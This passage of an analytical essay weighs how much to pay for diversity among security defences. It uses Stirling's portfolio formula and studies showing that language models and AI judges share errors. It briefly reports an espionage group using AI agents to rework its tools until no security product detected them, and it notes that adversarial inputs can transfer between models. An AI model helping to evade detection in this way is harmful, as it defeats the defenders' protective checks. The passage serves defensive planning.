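| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same basic architecture | +7.6 points | not measured |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

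On Helm, models' accuracy predicted shared mistakes much better than whether they came from the same developer. Buyers tend to want accurate models, and two accurate models from rival companies may have more errors in common than two mediocre ones. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, so an assessor who worked from contracts would have scored them as different.

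Many of those models are now out of date, but later tests of other models also found shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked at forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It found that the errors of any two models had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. If three forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging 3/(1 + 2r) independent ones. By this formula, the three models, with a mean correlation of 0.77, are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.14.

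Voting among models can be less accurate than using the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors are one reason the vote did worse, and the votes of the weaker models are presumably another.

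These figures are not beta factors, because Kim and colleagues' 60% measures agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. A planner needs to know how often the second model fails when the first one does. The difference is greatest for detectors that can only answer "dangerous" or "safe". If two such detectors both miss an attack, both have answered "safe", so their agreement on misses is 100% even if they fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of layered safeguards come closest to measuring the fraction of one detector's misses that the other also makes.

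The most direct test of a diversity score is Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how different every pair of models was in three ways:

- Semantic distance compares what the answers mean.
- Compression distance depends on how much one model's text helps a computer to compress the other's. Texts with many patterns in common compress well together.
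- Adjusted compression distance removes the part that comes from how often each character appears, leaving differences in how the characters are ordered.

Tieman and Markou then gave the models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks and checked which pairs made the same mistakes more often than expected, allowing for each model's accuracy and for the fact that nearly every model tends to pick certain wrong answers. Semantic distance on its own had almost no relationship with shared mistakes. Models that were further apart by unadjusted compression distance shared slightly more mistakes. Only the adjusted distance predicted fewer shared mistakes. With accuracy and semantic distance held constant, its rank correlation with shared mistakes was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks.

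This is good evidence that a diversity score can predict shared errors on tasks it wasn't built from. But the relationship is weak, as the score accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank (0.216 squared). The excess of shared mistakes was 48% lower for the most different pairs than for the most similar ones, but still above zero. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether a team of models chosen for their distance from one another performs better.

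Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. *Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian research group Gradient Institute, warns that such a failure looks like successful confirmation. It recommends checking with different methods, such as human review, fixed rules or AI judges with a different training history, rather than with copies of the same model or closely related ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same concern to software that AI writes, defends and tests, and cites evidence that inputs designed to fool one model can fool others with a similar structure. An attacker can create such inputs deliberately, so random test questions may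 understate the risk.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a single shared system combining several algorithms can perform at least as well as the same algorithms used separately, and often better. A small agency with one mediocre detector might well gain from a shared service that runs five. However, the argument concerns the quality of decisions. If every agency used the service, an outage would leave them all without a detector.

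### What a difference in design is worth

In most experiments that recorded both design differences and failures, using a different model or agent reduced shared failures somewhat, while using a different prompt did almost nothing. No design difference in any of these experiments made failures close to independent. The choice of distance, d, can also determine whether a score predicts anything. Tieman and Markou calculated three distances from the same answers, and only one was useful. An assessor who picks a reasonable-looking distance without testing it could easily pick one that is not useful.

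Basing d on shared dependencies is better justified for outages. But detectors with separate clouds, staff and AI developers can still miss the same attacks. A planner who sets d at 1 for them assumes that separately developed systems fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted.

Testing whether D predicts real joint failures would take an enormous amount of data. Suppose all the defences fail together in 2% of years in a typical low-scoring portfolio, and in 1% of years in a typical high-scoring one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 years of records from each group. Even if 100 governments in each group kept compatible records, that would take 23 years, and the defences would have changed by then.

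It is much quicker to give several defences the same test attacks, as Horvitz did with four DNA screening tools. Suppose two intrusion detectors each miss 100 of 1,000 test attacks, and 40 of the misses are the same. The second detector then misses 40% of what gets past the first, so an assessor could set d at 0.6. If the misses were independent, about ten would coincide and d would be 0.9. This d is based on failures rather than a comparison of designs, and the assessor can update it in an afternoon rather than decades when a vendor changes its model. It covers only the attacks in the test, so the planner should include new ones that the vendors haven't seen.

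## How much diversity to pay for when failure odds are unknown

Test attacks don't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and Stirling based his case for diversity on those dangers. In 1994 he argued that electricity planners should stop trying to predict every threat and concentrate on a solution that would help against many of them.

### The argument from ignorance

Stirling distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, a planner can list the possible outcomes and has good grounds for giving each a probability. Under uncertainty, the planner has the list but no basis for the probabilities. Under ignorance, the list is incomplete. His examples of ignorance include asbestos insulation and the CFC gases in aerosol cans, which did harm that nobody foresaw when people started using them. Surprises can also be pleasant, as with the laser, which Bell Labs hesitated to patent because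 it seemed to have no use.

His argument has four steps:

- Planners cannot list every threat or give each one a probability.
- Methods that need a full list or reliable probabilities will therefore mislead them.
- Spreading money over options that differ from one another gives some protection even against causes nobody has named.
- Diversity therefore deserves weight of its own, next to cost and performance.

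British energy history gives some support to the claim that planners can't foresee every threat. Grubb, Butler and Sinden point out in *Diversity and Security in UK Electricity Generation* that public debate focused on imported fuel, while the major interruptions of the previous three decades came from miners' strikes, domestic fuel blockades and occasional power cuts. But planners could easily have listed strikes as a possible threat, so this looks more like uncertainty than ignorance. Proteins rewritten by AI to get past DNA screening are probably a better example of ignorance, at least for people who designed screeners before such tools existed. Other threats to the same defences are ordinary risks. Cloud providers have outage records, for instance, so a planner who treated outages as unforeseeable would be ignoring useful evidence.

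The claim that probabilities mislead is too strong. Stirling is right that slightly different guesses, all of them reasonable, can lead to radically different answers. But a planner can avoid relying on any one guess by working out the probability at which the decision would change. Refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the issue either, because the purchase implies one. Suppose a strong defence stops 90% of attacks and a weaker, different one stops 70%, and half the money buys half the protection. Each pound that the planner moves to the weaker defence loses 0.2 units of protection in normal times and saves 0.7 if some unnamed cause disables only the strong defence. If that happens with probability u, the move breaks even when

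0.7u = 0.2(1 − u), so u = 0.22.

A planner who cares only about average protection should therefore buy the weaker defence only if the chance of such a failure is above 22%, which is high for a failure whose cause nobody can name. The threshold is lower if having no protection at all would be a disaster. It drops to 2.8% if protection is worth ten times as much when the strong defence is down. The argument from ignorance is therefore much more persuasive for catastrophes than for routine losses.

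The third step is that disparity protects against causes nobody has named. The obvious objection is that an assessor has to choose which attributes make two defences different, and this seems to require some idea of what could go wrong. Stirling's best reply is that describing the options is easier than describing every possible future. An assessor who notices that two detectors run on the same AI model doesn't need to know whether a bad update, a legal ban or a bankruptcy will put it out of use. Using separate models helps in all three cases, and in others nobody has foreseen.

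This reply works for any cause that acts through an attribute in the table. It fails when nobody has thought of the attribute, as happened at a reactor in 1998, when seals failed in both kinds of feedwater pump. Comparing several assessors' attributes makes such an omission less likely but can't rule it out. Spreading money over disparate options therefore protects against an unknown number of unnamed causes, but not all of them.

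Besides diversity, Stirling mentions flexibility, modularity and redundancy as responses to ignorance, and a government could instead spend the money on staff who can respond to any emergency. His argument therefore shows that diversity deserves some weight, but not how much, or whether the next pound would do more good elsewhere.

### Using covariances where data exist

Mean-variance portfolio theory is a well-established way for investors to diversify. They estimate each investment's average return, its variance (how widely returns spread around that average) and its covariance with every other investment (how far the two returns move together). They then choose the mix with the highest average return for the variance they will accept.

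This works well when there is plenty of data. Grubb and colleagues had 15 to 20 years of wind speeds from sites across Britain, which gave them correlations for 1,770 pairs of sites, so they didn't have to guess how different two sites were. Sites far apart had very low correlations, so spreading wind farms out makes their total output steadier.

The mathematics is also closer to Stirling's than the dispute suggests. Suppose every defence's performance has the same variance, σ², and d for each pair is 1 minus their correlation. The variance of the whole portfolio is then

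σ²(Σp² + 2Σ(1 − dᵢⱼ)pᵢpⱼ) = σ²(1 − 2D),

which is σ² divided by the effective number. A planner who trades average performance against D is therefore making the same choice as an investor who trades average return against variance. Stirling accepts past covariance as one way of measuring difference, when a single factor such as a fuel price captures what matters. The real disagreement is about where d should come from when it doesn't.

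Stirling criticised consulting firms that had applied portfolio theory to electricity, forestry and farming. The firms had to decide which scenarios to include and how likely each was, which is self-defeating if diversity is meant to guard against surprises. The calculations can be hard even with good data. Way's *Portfolio analysis for planning a sustainable energy future* used energy technologies' past rates of progress and volatility, but the problem was far too big to solve fully, so choosing which portfolios to examine took "sensible guesswork". Grubler and Fuss review portfolio theory alongside scenario analysis, which doesn't need a probability for each future. One scenario study they describe found energy efficiency and conservation to be the most robust option for limiting climate change.

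For defences, it is sensible to use measured failure correlations for attacks that several products have all faced, and shared dependencies for everything else. Two detectors that have never failed may share a flaw, but there are no failures from which to estimate a correlation.

### Attackers who adapt

Portfolio theory relies on the future resembling the past, which is a poor assumption about attackers who change their methods. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its tools until no security product detected them, which made those products' past detection rates irrelevant. This strengthens Stirling's case against relying on failure records. He also suggests that diversity can deter attacks, because an attack on one part of a diverse system does less damage and is therefore less attractive.

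However, the same attackers are a reason not to accept weaker defences for the sake of diversity. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a blog post on stacking layers of defence, OscarD (2025) argues that a capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort.

To see when this is right, suppose an attacker has to get past either three different layers that each stop 70% of new attacks, or one strong layer that stops 95%. Each reworked attack's chance of success is independent of earlier attempts.

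| What the attacker can do | Chance of passing three different layers | Chance of passing one strong layer |
|---|---|---|
| Make one attempt | 2.7% | 5% |
| Make ten attempts, learning only whether the whole attack worked | 24% | 40% |
| Make ten attempts, working past one layer at a time | 62% | 40% |

The three layers are better until the attacker can test each one separately, as the Russian group did with security products. A defender can therefore gain a lot by hiding which layer stopped an attack. Even in the bottom row, using different layers helps. If the three layers were copies of one product, an attack that passed one would pass them all, and an attacker with ten attempts would get through 97% of the time.

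Adaptive attackers make different layers more valuable than identical ones, but also make one strong layer more valuable than several weak ones. OscarD adds that extra components interact, which makes mistakes more likely and gives attackers more to exploit. Where products stand side by side, adding a different one can also give attackers another way in. OscarD also gives the main reason not to rely on a single strong layer: even thoroughly checked software may contain a flaw that its owners don't know about.

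### Putting a price on diversity

Stirling's value function makes the trade explicit. With both exponents in his diversity formula set to 1, the value of a whole portfolio is

V{S} = Σ rᵢpᵢ + δ Σ dᵢⱼpᵢpⱼιᵢⱼ.

The first sum is the performance of the individual defences. To get r for each defence, an assessor scores it on criteria such as cost and accuracy, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds the results. The second sum is D with an extra term, ι (iota), for interactions. This term is 1 if two defences don't affect each other, higher if they work better together and lower if they get in each other's way. The coefficient δ (delta) is how much performance the planner would give up for one more unit of D.

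Take the strong and the weak defence again, with r at 0.9 and 0.7. Suppose that d is 0.8 and that they don't interact. If the weaker one gets a share x of the budget, then

V{S} = 0.9 − 0.2x + 0.8δx(1 − x),

which is highest when x = 0.5 − 0.125/δ, or at zero if that is negative.

| δ | Best share for the weaker defence | Performance | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.85 | 0.150 |
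| 1 | 37.5% | 0.825 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 0.813 | 0.197 |
| Very large | almost 50% | 0.80 | 0.200 |

At δ = 0.5, the planner gives up 0.05 of performance, which Stirling calls the diversity premium. A high δ suits a planner who fears that the performance estimates leave out something important, rather than one who trusts them. Most of the change happens at low values of δ, with a quarter of the budget moving as δ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and about 6% as it rises from 1 to 2.

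With two defences, δ, d and ι affect the answer only through their product, so doubling d has the same effect as doubling δ. If another assessor sets d at 0.3, the weaker defence gets nothing until δ is above 0.67. Two officials who value diversity equally can therefore want very different budgets if they set d differently.

Interactions between defences can also affect the best mix. In illustrative figures for British electricity, Stirling set the interaction term ι at 4/3 for gas and wind, because gas turbines can quickly make up for a drop in the wind, and at 2/3 for nuclear and wind, because reactors adjust slowly. In the example with δ at 0.5, two detectors that improve each other's alerts (ι = 4/3) would justify a 31% share for the weaker one. If they interfered with each other (ι = 2/3), its share would be 12.5%. One weakness of the formula is that it multiplies ι by the disparity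 d, so two nearly identical defences get almost no credit for working well together.

Stirling saw no strong reason for this function to add performance and diversity rather than combine them in some other way, or to link them with a single number. He suggested instead discarding any portfolio if another is better on performance or diversity and no worse on the other, and letting people choose among the rest. In the example, this rules out giving the weaker defence more than half the money, whatever δ is, but it allows any share from 0% to 50%, so it is little help in dividing a budget.

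The function also assumes that every pound spent on a defence is equally effective. OscarD notes that the thousandth nuclear warhead adds far less deterrence than the tenth. If the last quarter of the budget would earn only 0.6 per unit if spent on the strong defence, the planner should spend it on the weaker one even with δ at zero. Stirling accounts for this by dividing an option into tranches, each with its own performance score. A planner who skips that step may credit diversity with a benefit that comes from diminishing returns.

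### What nine energy experts chose

Yoshizawa and colleagues interviewed experts in Britain and Japan, using a computer to show each one how the best electricity mix changed as δ rose.

The results varied widely. An executive at a British utility got a mix of 95% nuclear power and 5% fuel cells with no weight on diversity (δ = 0), and many other options entered as δ rose. Solar panels dominated the mix for the head of a private Japanese research institute at every δ. The limits that a Japanese government official set on each source added up to little more than total demand, so they determined the mix almost regardless of δ.

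Some options entered the mix and then dropped out as δ rose. For one British economist, these included wind and tidal stream power, which performed well but resembled other renewables that were more distinctive. Liquefied natural gas dropped out of two Japanese experts' mixes in the same way. The cause is the same feature of D that counted against the third intrusion detector. Adding attributes, as Yoshizawa and colleagues recommend, therefore won't always help, because the formula can exclude a useful option even when its ratings are accurate.

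The clearest difference was between the British experts, who tended to favour gas and wind, and the Japanese experts, who tended to favour coal, nuclear and hydro. The countries have different resources, and nine people are too few to support a conclusion about either country. This difference persisted as δ rose, but the experts moved closer together on their next largest difference, which was between solar and biomass on one side and wave and tidal power on the other. Yoshizawa and colleagues see this as some evidence that diversity can help people with opposing views to agree. However, part of the effect is automatic, because a higher δ moves everyone from their favourites towards a broader mix.

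Changing one expert's inputs could also matter. Coal with carbon capture disappeared from every mix when the researchers used the economist's most pessimistic score for it. But results typically differed more between experts than they did when one expert's inputs were changed. A planner should therefore compare several assessors' answers before refining one assessor's figures. *Uncertainty and the dangers of monocultures in regulation, analysis, and practice*, a 2016 working paper, similarly warns that international harmonisation can narrow how government officials think as well as how they act, which leaves them vulnerable to unexpected problems.

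### The case for one good supplier

Diversity has drawbacks besides the lower performance of the second-best option. Stirling mentions lost economies of scale, less standardisation, higher transaction costs and weaker accountability.

*The guiding objective for addressing cyber risk* (Pell, Burley and Siers, 2026) discusses what 15 senior professionals told Burley and Siers about relying on few suppliers. One supplier can offer a single set of controls, automatic sharing of threat information and simpler patching, and staff who work with only one system can learn it thoroughly. Too many suppliers can produce a "Frankenstein effect", in which uncoordinated patches and inconsistent security rules leave gaps. These are the opinions of experienced people, not a comparison of failure records, but the drawbacks of using many suppliers seem plausible.

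The cost of duplicating staff and training can reverse the decision to buy a second defence. Suppose each defence in the example takes 10% of the budget before it protects anything. Buying only the strong one leaves 90% of the budget and gives a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Buying both leaves 80%, and with δ at 0.5 the best split is worth only 0.756, so the second defence isn't worth buying, although it would be without the fixed cost. It becomes worthwhile only when δ reaches 0.8, where its share of the remaining money jumps from zero to 37.5%. Small pilot purchases made for diversity may therefore be the worst choice, because they incur the fixed cost and provide little protection.

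A small agency with one overworked security team will often do better with one strong supplier. But its staff may come to depend entirely on the supplier's knowledge, and consolidation can hide complexity rather than remove it. One participant, asked about companies further down the supply chain, said "I have no way of knowing my impact radius." Pell and colleagues also point out that replacing a supplier can move the dependency to the new one. France is moving a national health data hub from Microsoft to a French provider, which reduces its reliance on American companies but could leave public services exposed to a fire or outage at the new provider.

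They recommend aiming for resilience, which includes redundancy, contingency plans and fast recovery, and treating concentration and diversity as means to that end. For a planner who chooses a single supplier, this suggests paying for a tested fallback and a contract that lets the agency take its data elsewhere. Both cost less than running two full systems all year, and both help whatever the cause of the failure. The fallback must not depend on the supplier it would replace.

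### When "diversity" is a sales pitch

Because δ and d are judgements, people can use them to justify what they already wanted. Stirling warns that advocates often talk about diversity as if it were a quality of one option, when only a whole portfolio can have it. They may favour that option for other reasons, and diversity sounds so good that it is hard to oppose. Sovacool makes a similar complaint about the "portfolio approach" in American energy policy, which in his view claimed to include every energy source but heavily favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. He isn't neutral between the options either, since five renewable sources rank first in his own estimates of full social cost.

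The equivalent for defences would be a vendor who sells an AI detector as "adding diversity" to an agency that already uses the same AI model elsewhere. The agency can test this claim by asking for the second sum in V{S} with and without the product. It should also ask what else the same δ would justify buying. If a δ of 0.5 justifies this detector, it may also justify a competitor that is cheaper or more different, and an advocate who applies it to only one product is engaged in special pleading.

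Anyone who proposes a purchase because it adds diversity should disclose every attribute, rating and weight, along with δ, any interaction terms and any limits on the shares. They should report performance scores separately, so that readers can see how much worse the option is. The most useful figure is the lowest δ at which the option enters the portfolio. For the weaker defence, this was 0.25 at first and 0.8 after adding fixed costs. Officials can then debate whether diversity is worth that much. It also helps to settle the attributes and weights before anyone sees which product benefits from them.

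Stirling's 1998 example shows how disclosure lets readers find and dispute a model's assumptions. He printed nearly all the inputs on one page, including suggested codes for fuel type (1 for fossil, 0 for nuclear and −1 for renewable). These codes put nuclear power halfway between the other two, so it counts as only half as different from coal as wind is. An option in the middle tends to do badly as δ rises, and in his results nuclear power never had a larger share than renewables combined. Other inputs also counted against it, and he warned readers not to draw conclusions about real policy. But a supporter of nuclear power could find the codes, object that the three fuels are equally different from one another, and rerun the calculation.

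A government can't always publish its inputs so freely, because attackers could use a table of what its defences depend on to choose which supplier to disable. It can still give the full table to auditors and to an assessor with no stake in the purchase, and publish the weights, δ and the results under other reasonable values.
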